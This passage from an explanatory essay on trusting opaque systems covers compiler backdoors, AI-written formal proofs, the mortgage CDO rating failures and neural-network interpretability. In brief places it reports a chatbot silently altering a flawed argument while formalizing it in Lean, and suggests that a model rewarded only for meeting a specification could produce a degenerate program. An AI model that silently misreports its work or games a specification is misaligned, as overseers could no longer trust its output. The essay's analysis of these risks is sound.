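Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system and not the Thompson who evolved the circuit, gave a different reason to worry about machine code in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, and their makers use the old version to compile the new one. Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, and adds the whole alteration again whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker can then delete every trace of the alteration from the source.

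People who read the source of the password program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, yet each new compiler inherits the alteration from the one before. Thompson concluded that nobody can establish that a program is trustworthy just by studying its source, however carefully. The members of a team could between them understand every line of their program's source and still be mistaken about what the machine does.

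In 2005, David A. Wheeler developed a reply that uses an independent compiler from another maker. An engineer uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source, which produces a new compiler. Its machine code will differ from the suspect's, since different makers choose different instructions, but it should do the same job. The engineer then compiles the same source with the new compiler. If the suspect is unaltered and always gives the same output for the same input, the final file should match, bit for bit, the one the suspect produces from its own source. A hidden alteration that only the suspect contains would make the files differ.

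When Wheeler tried this on a small C compiler called tcc, ordinary bugs made the files differ at first. The method fails if an attacker has altered both compilers in the same way, which is less likely when they have nothing in common. Independent compilers are becoming easier to obtain, now that a team of Claude agents has written one for C. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source.

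### What people must trust when they have a proof

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing machine-checked proofs is an ideal job for language models, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. People who rely on the result have to trust the checker, the specification, and the mathematical description of whatever the program runs on.

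Until recently the main obstacle was the amount of work required. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia finished proving that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires for every input. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines for each line of code.

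The work exposed 144 faults in the C code that earlier use had not. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the processor and a small amount of low-level code were correct. A later project proved that the machine code matched the C, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct.

Proving code correct has since come to take much less work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests that programmers had already written for Google's OSS-Fuzz project. These are small programs that feed random data to a library and check for crashes. The new specifications required each test program to finish normally on every input below a certain size, whereas the old tests had tried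 only some inputs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers only 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes. It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers place in their own code). It applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, whereas most phones and servers use other kinds.

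These proofs are too long for anyone to have read. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts them at about 180 million lines. Reading one line a second without sleep, a person would need nearly six years to finish. While trying to prove that the libraries were safe, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One of them made libexpat, a library that reads XML files, write past the end of its memory on certain inputs.

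The guarantee doesn't cover library functions that the test programs never call, and it doesn't rule out wrong answers. An image library that turned every file into a blank picture would pass. Claude proved stronger properties for a few programs. OpenNET mentions a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to the published standard for its format.

The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. If a compiler bug had made one of the test programs crash, the proof would have failed. The proofs could still miss Thompson's alteration, because a backdoor need not make a program crash. Only a specification that covers both what the program should do and what it must never do would rule it out.

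Other companies are extending the method to the x86 processors found in most servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete Linux program from start to exit, including its standard C library. AI models guided by people helped build the proof.

### Proving the wrong thing

The hardest part of this work is deciding what to prove. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A correct specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. This kind of condition is easy to leave out, because no sensible programmer would write a sorting program that discards its input. A search program or an AI model that gets credit only for meeting the specification might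 well produce such a program.

A proof can also describe a slightly different program from the one that runs. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. The programmer Jon Bentley published a version in the 1980s with an argument that it was correct. Joshua Bloch followed it when writing the binary search in Java's standard library, and in 2006 announced that both versions failed on lists of more than about a billion items. They found the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum, and on such lists the sum overflowed. Bentley had reasoned as if the program's whole numbers could be any size, when in fact they had a maximum, and replacing x*2/2 with x involves the same mistake.

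That argument was on paper, but machine-checked proofs have the same weakness. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems in which several computers cooperate. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the proved code, mostly where it met unproved code, and none was in the logic that the proofs covered.

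AI makes specifications easier to write, but it also makes it easier to get a bad one without noticing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark. Researchers asked a model to translate the false statement "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into the formal language Lean. Adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the value by 9, so the right answer is 45. The model's translation made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the translation even though the original statement is false.

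In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it returned more or less the textbook version of the method. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the view that specifications need experts, but their examples come from other people's research.

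In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Alperen Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but gets little confidence from hearing that someone has formally verified a system, because the phrase can mean so many things. It is more useful to ask what the proof covers and who has read the specification. Anyone can answer these questions for a sorting program, because its specification takes two lines. A specification for a pension system might run to hundreds of pages, with its own authors, exceptions and forgotten reasons, and the organization would then have a second large artifact to understand.

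### A theorem that became certain before people understood it

In mathematics the specification is the statement of the theorem, which is often short, so a proof can make people certain of a result long before they understand it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls working through a colleague's manuscript as a student in 1985. After many hours he was satisfied with every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

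Something similar happened to a whole field in October 2026. It involved 3-SAT, a puzzle about variables that can each be true or false. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true", and the task is to find out whether some choice of values meets them all. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices. Cleverer methods than trying them all need about 2^(*cn*) steps for some *c* below 1, and researchers had gradually found methods with a smaller *c*. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could bring *c* below some fixed value above zero. Researchers used this proposal, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard.

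OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI to refute the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2 to the power of O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed positive number. The result changed the theory of computing, but the fraction shrinks too slowly to speed up anyone's software. With natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it is about 0.71 for a million variables, and halving it would take more than 10^100 variables.

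According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, and staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. On the website that hosts the paper, where contributors are asked how much of their work people understand, the paper has the label "Human understanding: some parts".

Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to treat the hypothesis as false.

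A formal proof gives certainty about the theorem, but not automatically about the paper that explains it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that AI models, not a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a Lean proof can be valid when the written argument is wrong. They gave a chatbot a false argument for a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 when *x* is 0, although the expression equals 1 there. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the proof.

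The same researchers found mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. One estimate needs four extra derivatives of a function in the paper but five in Lean. This does not affect the theorem, but somebody who studies the paper to understand the result may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

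Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis result that gave up some of the algorithm's speed. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that it also gave a new way to simulate a theoretical computer that can guess. Fortnow also explained the result's limits. For example, the algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

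Such quick progress is not guaranteed. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check a large number of cases. In 2005, Georges Gonthier produced a machine-checked version of about 60,000 lines. It removed the remaining doubts about the proof, but mathematicians still had no short explanation of why four colours are enough.

Researchers on 3-SAT also had to find out which of their older results still held. The failure of the hypothesis removed the reason for believing those results, though it did not make them false. In November, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, turned to a hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not refute. It rules out only much faster methods, which take about 2 to the power of *n*^(1−ε) steps for some fixed ε above zero. They showed that researchers can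 still translate 3-SAT into another problem to obtain limits on how fast anyone can solve that problem, though these limits are slightly weaker than those from the old hypothesis.

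## Mortgage securities that their makers and raters misjudged

Engineers can test compiled code, or prove something about it, before anyone relies on it, but nobody can test a thirty-year mortgage in advance. Investors who buy a claim on thousands of mortgages have to rely on a forecast of how many borrowers will stop paying and whether they will stop at the same time. Before 2007, banks built several layers of contracts on top of American mortgages. Rating agencies, which grade debts by how likely investors are to be repaid, gave most of these contracts their top grade.

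Forecasts for mortgage securities were badly wrong. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses from the financial crisis at $1.4 trillion. The largest category, $290 billion, came from contracts two steps removed from the mortgages. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, used 87 interviews and many documents from the time to work out how the people who made and rated these contracts had judged them.

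### From mortgages to CDOs

A bank that lends money for a house may wait decades to get it all back. Securitization lets the bank get it back at once by selling several thousand mortgages to a separate legal entity, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. The borrowers' monthly payments then go to the investors. The modern American version began in 1970 as a government programme that guaranteed investors against defaults. In 1977 Bank of America sold the first modern mortgage securities without such a guarantee.

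Without a guarantee, someone has to bear the losses when borrowers default. Banks divided the securities into tranches, slices that are repaid in a fixed order. Suppose a $100 million pool of mortgages has a senior tranche of $80 million, a middle one of $15 million and a bottom one of $5 million. If defaults cost $3 million, only the bottom investors lose money. If they cost $12 million, the bottom investors lose all $5 million and the middle ones lose $7 million. The senior investors lose nothing until losses pass $20 million. The lower tranches pay more interest in return for the extra risk.

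By the 2000s many of the mortgages were subprime, meaning the borrowers had poor credit histories. About four-fifths of a typical subprime security still had the top rating, AAA. The middle tranches were usually rated around BBB, close to the lowest rating that many funds may buy, and were harder to sell.

Banks used the BBB tranches to make collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which they had invented in the 1980s to securitize company debts. They bought BBB tranches from many mortgage securities, pooled them and divided the pool into new tranches. The rating agencies rated most of each CDO AAA. Since BBB tranches paid more interest than investors demanded from AAA ones, the bank could keep most of the difference. Banks sometimes pooled tranches of CDOs in the same way to make CDOs of CDOs. In 2006 they issued $307.7 billion of CDOs made from mortgage securities and similar products.

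### Two loans and one assumption

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use two loans to show how a safe security can be made from risky ones. Each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing, and otherwise repays $1. A bank pools the loans and sells two slices that each promise $1. The junior slice fails if either loan defaults, and the senior slice fails only if both do.

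If the defaults are independent, the chance that both loans default is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The bank has turned two loans that each had a 10% risk into one fairly safe slice and one very risky one. But if the two loans always default together, perhaps because both borrowers work at the same factory, both slices fail 10% of the time. An investor who assumed independence has then underestimated the senior slice's risk by a factor of ten.

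The risks of the two slices add up to 20% in both cases, so pooling and slicing move risk from the senior slice to the junior one without reducing the total. The amount moved depends on the correlation between defaults, which runs from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always coincide. The senior slice would fail 3.7% of the time at a correlation of 0.3 and 8.2% of the time at 0.8.

The bank can also take the junior slice, pair it with a junior slice from two other loans, and cut the pair in the same way. If all four loans are independent, the new senior slice fails 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%, of the time. That makes it safer than any of the original loans, even though it consists entirely of slices that cautious investors didn't want. If all four loans default together, it fails 10% of the time, as often as a single loan.

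In real pools, which are much larger, repackaging can turn a modest error into a disaster. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. Each pool's middle tranche began to lose money when the pool's losses passed 6% and was worthless at 12%. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and cut it at the same two points, and the new middle tranche earned an AAA rating.

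Next they supposed that the true chance of default was 10%. The original senior tranches lost about 0.01% of their expected value and the original middle tranches about 8%, but the new middle tranche lost half. It lost so much because its investors start to lose money once the 40 original middle tranches together lose 6%. Those tranches lose less than 1% on average at a 5% chance of default, but about 8% at a 10% chance. Even a rise to 7.5% lowered the new tranche's rating from AAA to the BBB range. When the correlation was 0.6 instead of the assumed 0.2, the new middle tranche lost a quarter of its expected value.

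### Two groups of specialists

Somebody therefore had to know how likely BBB tranches from different mortgage securities were to fail together. MacKenzie found that neither of two groups at the rating agencies took responsibility for this question.

One group rated mortgage securities, using methods based on past waves of defaults. Standard & Poor's, one of the three main agencies, gave a tranche an AAA rating only if it would survive defaults on the scale of the Great Depression, adjusted for how risky the mortgages were. The group allowed for bad times by assuming a very high default rate, and it penalized pools with too many houses in one region. It hardly ever calculated a correlation. Most investors in these securities worried less about defaults than about borrowers repaying early when interest rates fell, a habit from the days of government guarantees.

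The other group rated CDOs. Its members had started out rating company debts and used mathematical models in which correlation was a central number. When CDOs made of mortgage securities appeared, the agencies gave them to this group, which took its colleagues' ratings of the mortgage securities as given and ran its usual models on them. This saved a great deal of work and was how the agencies already handled CDOs made of company bonds.

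A company bond carries a lot of risk specific to that company, such as a failed product or a dishonest manager. Pooling a hundred bonds averages much of this out. A mortgage security already contains thousands of mortgages from all over the country, so one borrower's divorce or one town's factory closure makes little difference to it. Its remaining risk is mostly that something will hit borrowers everywhere, such as a national fall in house prices, and pooling it with other mortgage securities does little to reduce that risk. The agencies therefore counted the benefit of diversification twice, once when they rated the mortgage securities and again when they rated the CDO that pooled them.

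They could do so because the assumed correlation was 0.3. Standard & Poor's had used that figure for companies in the same industry, partly because it produced ratings similar to those from an older method. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, the agency had seen too few defaults on mortgage securities to estimate a reliable figure for them, so it used 0.3 again. Moody's used a similar figure. At the time 0.3 looked cautious, because losses on different pools of American mortgages between 1995 and 2002 had a correlation of only 0.06. Another interviewee thought a figure of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB tranches unprofitable to build.

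Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency calculated the correlation between BBB tranches from the underlying mortgages, out of curiosity. They applied a simple model to the mortgage pools, spread the losses over the securities and recorded how often the BBB tranches failed together. The correlation was about 0.8. They never wrote up the result because they were not responsible for rating these CDOs and knew that their method was crude.

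The agencies did better when one group rated both layers. CDOs made from tranches of company CDOs had the same two-layer structure, but CDO specialists rated both layers. They merged all the underlying company debts into one pool and ran their model on that, so they counted diversification only once. These products were less profitable for banks, and their market stayed much smaller. The agencies earned fees from both kinds of product, so the comparison is good evidence that the division of labour mattered apart from the fees. It isn't conclusive, because merging the debts of hundreds of companies is far easier than merging hundreds of thousands of mortgages.

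Knowledge was divided in the market too, much as it was between the Post Office and Fujitsu in the Horizon case. Specialists in mortgage securities knew that fraud and careless lending were spreading, while specialists in CDOs knew how much depended on correlation. Few people knew both, and before the crisis almost nobody warned publicly about CDOs made from mortgage securities, which one insider called a "very boring part" of the market.

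### Forecasts and outcomes

MacKenzie compares the chances of default that Standard & Poor's built into its CDO software in June 2006 with how subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had fared by July 2009.

| Rating of the tranche | Forecast defaults within three years | Actual defaults by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
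| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

The periods don't match exactly, because the securities were between one and a half and four and a half years old in July 2009, but the mismatch can't explain errors this large. Defaults were more than 300 times as common as forecast on A tranches and more than 100 times as common on BBB tranches.

The AAA tranches of the original mortgage securities held up best. The agencies had downgraded many of them, but only one in a thousand had defaulted, even though American mortgages had by then been through something close to the Depression-style test. The AAA tranches of CDOs fared worse because the BBB tranches underneath them failed together. More than 80% of the CDOs of this kind issued in 2007 soon had what their contracts called an event of default, usually because the pool had become worth less than the top tranches alone. Morgan Stanley sold some AAA CDO tranches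 for 7% of their face value.

The forecasts relied on a short and lucky record. Large-scale subprime lending was new and had been through only one recession, a mild one in the early 2000s. Late payments on subprime mortgages doubled within six months in 2000, yet most investors lost nothing, partly because house prices kept rising and borrowers in trouble could sell. In March 2007 an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, asked the rating agency Fitch what would happen to its model if house prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for a long period. According to the firm's chief executive, whom Coval and colleagues quote, Fitch answered that the model would break down completely. Mortgage securities had been reliable under the conditions tested, which did not include a national fall in house prices.

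CDOs also removed an independent check. Investors in BBB tranches had once done their own research. They asked for the records of the individual mortgages, took up to a week to study them, and could refuse to buy until the bank replaced the worst loans. By 2006 CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB tranches. CDO managers often had less than a day to review them, and even managers who disliked what they saw had to buy something, because they earned their fees by completing the CDO.

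### What a careful investor could have found out

Andrew Haldane, then an official at the Bank of England, thought no investor could have read enough to understand these products. In *Rethinking the financial network* (2009), he counted about 200 pages of documents for a typical mortgage security. A CDO containing 150 such securities came with 300 pages of its own, so a diligent investor had 30,300 pages to read. For a CDO made of 125 of these CDOs, he gave a total of more than a billion pages.

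The last figure is wrong because it multiplies pages by pages. Haldane's numbers give 125 × 30,300 pages, plus 300 for the outer contract, or about 3.8 million. Reading them at two minutes a page would still take one person more than 60 years of full-time work.

Reading the pages probably would not have helped much. The careful buyers of BBB tranches had worked from electronic loan records, which a computer can search in an hour or two. The correlation between the tranches did not appear on any of the pages, and the specialists who estimated it at 0.8 used a simple model.

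Some products may have flaws that no amount of diligence could expose. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) imagine a seller who knows that certain classes of loans are "lemons", which will all default. Buyers know roughly how many lemons to expect but not which classes they are in. The seller must put all the loans into a large number of CDOs. If the seller spreads the lemons at random, they do little harm. But the seller can secretly concentrate them in some of the CDOs.

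A small share of lemons can make a CDO far more likely to fail. In the paper's simple model, every good loan has a 50% chance of defaulting, and every lemon defaults. Suppose a CDO contains 10,000 loans and pays its investors unless more than 5,150 default. If all the loans are good, 5,000 will default on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the CDO fails about once in 740 times. If the seller replaces 300 of the loans (3%) with lemons, the average rises to 5,150 and the CDO fails about half the time.

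To spot the pattern, buyers who can see the contents of every CDO would have to find a group of CDOs that draw unusually often on the same group of loan classes. If 50 of 1,000 classes are lemons, there are about 10^85 possible groups of 50 to consider. Computer scientists call this the densest subgraph problem, which is to find a set of dots with unusually many lines between them in a network of dots and lines. Arora and colleagues assume that no method can reliably detect such a set in polynomial time when someone has hidden it in a random network of the right proportions. Polynomial time means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If their assumption is true, publishing the contents of every CDO would not stop this kind of cheating.

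Nobody has proved the assumption, though it is consistent with the best methods known when the paper was written. It concerns very large networks, so little follows from it about any particular set of CDOs. The result also depends heavily on the type of contract. The damage is greatest when a CDO pays nothing once defaults pass the limit. Hidden lemons cost buyers much less with ordinary tranches, where investors lose only the excess. The paper also describes contracts that would resist this kind of tampering in its simple model.

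The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not contradict the assumption. The new algorithms for 3-SAT still take longer than polynomial time, so a buyer who rewrote the search as a 3-SAT problem would be no better off in practice. The refutation did weaken the case that dense subgraphs are hard to find in general, because one of the arguments for this started from the hypothesis. Another argument, which doesn't use the hypothesis, still stands. *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm, 2020) shows that even approximate solutions to the densest subgraph problem are hard to find if it is as hard as it seems to find a clique that someone has hidden in a random network. A clique is a set of dots that are all joined to each other. This doesn't establish the exact assumption about CDOs, and the refutation of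 the older hypothesis is a reason not to be too sure of any of these assumptions.

There is no evidence that sellers hid lemons in this way before 2007, though according to the paper, such hiding might be impossible to detect. The rating agencies' mistake was much easier to find.

### Whether people knew and looked away

Many people believe that the bankers and raters fully understood the danger and were paid to ignore it, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. The banks that sold the securities also paid for the ratings, and could choose whichever agency was most generous. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating securitizations and similar products. Coval and colleagues quote e-mails that American regulators found at one agency. An analyst complained that the agency's model missed half the risk of a deal, and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate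 it". A manager hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired" before the "house of cards" faltered.

Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable and that the rating agencies had been essential to it. Some of its strongest evidence came from Clayton, a company that banks had hired to check samples of the mortgages they were buying. Over 18 months in 2006 and 2007, Clayton found that 28% of the loans it examined fell short of the lenders' own standards without good reason. The banks accepted 39% of those loans anyway, and the commission found that they had not told investors about Clayton's results.

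Those banks withheld important information about the loans, but it's harder to argue that they also understood the CDOs, because they kept so many of them. The top tranches paid too little interest to attract many outside buyers, so Merrill Lynch and Citigroup kept most of those they made. Citigroup lost $34.1 billion on such CDOs and Merrill Lynch lost $26.1 billion. A banker who knew that a product was worthless would have had good reason to sell it, or at least to stop making it. A trader with a yearly bonus might have cared less, but someone would still have had to approve the risk.

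The best test is a group of traders at Morgan Stanley who were sure that subprime mortgages would go bad. They bought $2 billion of credit default swaps, a kind of insurance that would pay out if BBB tranches defaulted. To cover the expensive premiums, they sold insurance on about $16 billion of AAA tranches of CDOs, which consisted largely of BBB tranches like the ones they were betting against. When the BBB tranches failed together, the AAA tranches failed too, and the bank lost $9 billion. The traders had missed this connection even though they expected the mortgages to fail and had a great deal of money at stake. Merrill Lynch could have bought $2 billion of the AAA insurance from them but declined over a price difference of $800,000 a year.

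Others judged these securities correctly. The hedge fund manager John Paulson made $15 billion for his fund in 2007, mainly by buying insurance on mortgage securities and CDOs. Goldman Sachs sold or insured its own holdings several months before the crisis. It had also been modelling CDOs from the mortgages up since about 2006, which gave gloomier results than the usual method, although MacKenzie could not establish whether this influenced its decision. So it was possible to see the danger with the information and computers of the time. But to bet against BBB tranches, investors only had to believe that many borrowers would default, and the Morgan Stanley traders believed that too.

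The pessimists' bets also made the eventual losses larger. Banks created CDOs to sell the insurance that the pessimists were buying. These CDOs owned no mortgage securities and paid their investors out of the premiums. Banks had been running short of BBB tranches to repackage, and the bets allowed them to keep making CDOs. Investors' combined losses on a tranche could now be far larger than the tranche's value. In at least one case, Paulson helped choose the securities for a CDO that he was betting against. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Goldman Sachs for not telling the other investors, and the bank settled for $550 million.

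Incentives explain the bad loans and the silence about them very well. They also help explain why the gap between the two groups of raters lasted. Merging the two analyses would have been slow and expensive, and would probably have led to fewer AAA ratings and fewer fees, so people paid by the deal had little reason to try it. But the losses at Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch are hard to explain unless many of the people involved believed in the ratings.

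### What the later rules changed

In 2014 the SEC responded to the crisis by requiring anyone offering mortgage securities to the public to publish data on every loan in a form that computers can read. The rule does not cover private sales to large investors. Banks had sold most CDOs that way, and sellers of mortgage securities without a government guarantee have since relied almost entirely on private sales. Loan data would have helped investors in 2006 to see how poor the mortgages were, but to learn how the BBB tranches would behave together, they would still have had to do the calculation that the rating agencies skipped.

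American and European rules also require whoever packages the loans to keep at least 5% of the risk, with exemptions in the United States for safer mortgages. This gives banks a reason not to sell loans they know to be bad. The requirement would have changed less for CDOs, because the banks that made them were already keeping much more than 5%. An SEC rule adopted in 2023 generally bars those who put a securitization together from betting against it for a year after the sale.

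The European Union went furthest in simplifying these products. Since 2019 it has banned securitizations of other securitizations, with a few exceptions. It also lets banks hold less capital against products that qualify as "simple, transparent and standardised", which must contain loans of a similar type and come with a model of how the payments flow. The ban would have prevented most of the CDOs described here. It stops banks from building products that depend on how tranches of different mortgage securities fail together, so nobody has to understand how they do.

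## Trained neural networks

The European Union could ban most CDOs because banks have simpler ways to raise money for mortgages. But AI companies only know how to make a capable language model, a program that reads and writes text, by training it. Training produces a program that nobody wrote or can fully explain.

### Training by reducing error

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through dozens of layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Large models have many billions of weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

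A network with a single weight can show how training improves a network. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight *w*, which starts at 1, and the right answer for an input of 2 is 6. The network gives 2, an error of 4 and a squared error of 16. Calculus gives the slope, which is how fast the squared error changes as *w* changes. Here the slope is −16, so raising *w* reduces the error. The training program raises *w* by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The network now gives 3.6, and its squared error is 5.76. After a few more steps, *w* settles close to 3.

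To train a language model, the program takes a passage of real text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and calculates the slope of the error for all the weights at once. It then adjusts each weight slightly to make the right token more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The students improved the rolling wheel by trial and selection, but this program can calculate which way to change each weight.

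Companies then train the model further to make it a useful assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages for ChatGPT. In the first, the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or by other models. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the training program scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. Their relative importance shapes how the model behaves.

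The developers wrote the training program, chose the data and rewards, and have the test results. They can also read every weight. But they don't know what procedure the weights carry out when the model summarizes a contract or refuses a request. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener controls the water, the light and the trellis but not the plant's exact shape.

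A trained network has no author whose reasons someone could recover, whereas Horizon's programmers had reasons for what they wrote, even if nobody could later reconstruct them all. Developers can also be wrong about which stage of training produced a trait. A Google DeepMind team found that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seemed to come from initial training combined with the imitation of good answers, not from reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and warned that the finding might not apply to other models.

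### A small network that adds on a circle

Researchers have come close to fully explaining some very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network with a little over 200,000 weights, trained to add two numbers and start again from zero at 113. In this arithmetic, 100 + 20 gives 7, much as ten o'clock plus five hours gives three o'clock. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

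The network soon got every training pair right and most of the others wrong, which means it had memorized the examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. The network had learned a general method, which works like this:

1. It places each number on a circle. On one of its circles, each unit is worth 14/113 of a full turn, so the number *a* sits at 14*a*/113 of a turn. The network represents that position by the sine and cosine of the angle.
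2. It combines the two angles with the school formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching formula for the sine. This gives the position of *a* + *b*.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it turns back by *c*'s angle and takes the cosine of the angle that is left. If *c* is the right answer, nothing is left and the cosine is 1. For any other *c* it is lower.

One circle would not separate the answers well. If each unit is 14/113 of a turn, an answer that is wrong by 8 is off by 112/113 of a turn, which is almost a full turn, so its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore adds up the cosines from five circles, on which each unit is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

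Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways. They found the expected wave patterns throughout the weights and in the activity of the neurons, the network's basic units. Scores calculated from the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's final scores. Replacing the final scores with the calculated ones cut the test error to about a fifth, which suggests that what the formula left out did not help the network add. When they removed the five frequencies that correspond to the circles, the network did no better than guessing, but when they removed all the other frequencies, it did slightly better than before.

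The researchers also used this explanation to study how the network had changed during training. They measured how well it did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The general method had been forming gradually while the test scores stayed low, so the scores alone would not have revealed it. They jumped only later, as training removed what the network had memorized.

Understanding a mechanism this well also lets people change the design. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts the structure of such a network so that it has less freedom to memorize and learns the general method sooner.

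But an explanation of one network may not fit another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes research on networks that learned the same kind of addition by a method researchers call "pizza", instead of the "clock" method above. Some networks used several methods in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the training settings alone could produce different circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out a step).

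Nobody needed the explanation to trust this network, since a computer can test all 12,769 pairs in a moment. Explanations of large language models would be more valuable, because nobody can test those models completely, but are also much harder to find.

### Tracing circuits in a large model

Interpretability is the study of what computations a trained network performs. In large language models, most neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them.

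Anthropic's researchers deal with this by training a second network to imitate parts of the first. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive and often correspond to something people can name, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "grab it". In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one of these networks for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a time. For a given piece of text, they could graph which features had influenced which others on the way to the answer.

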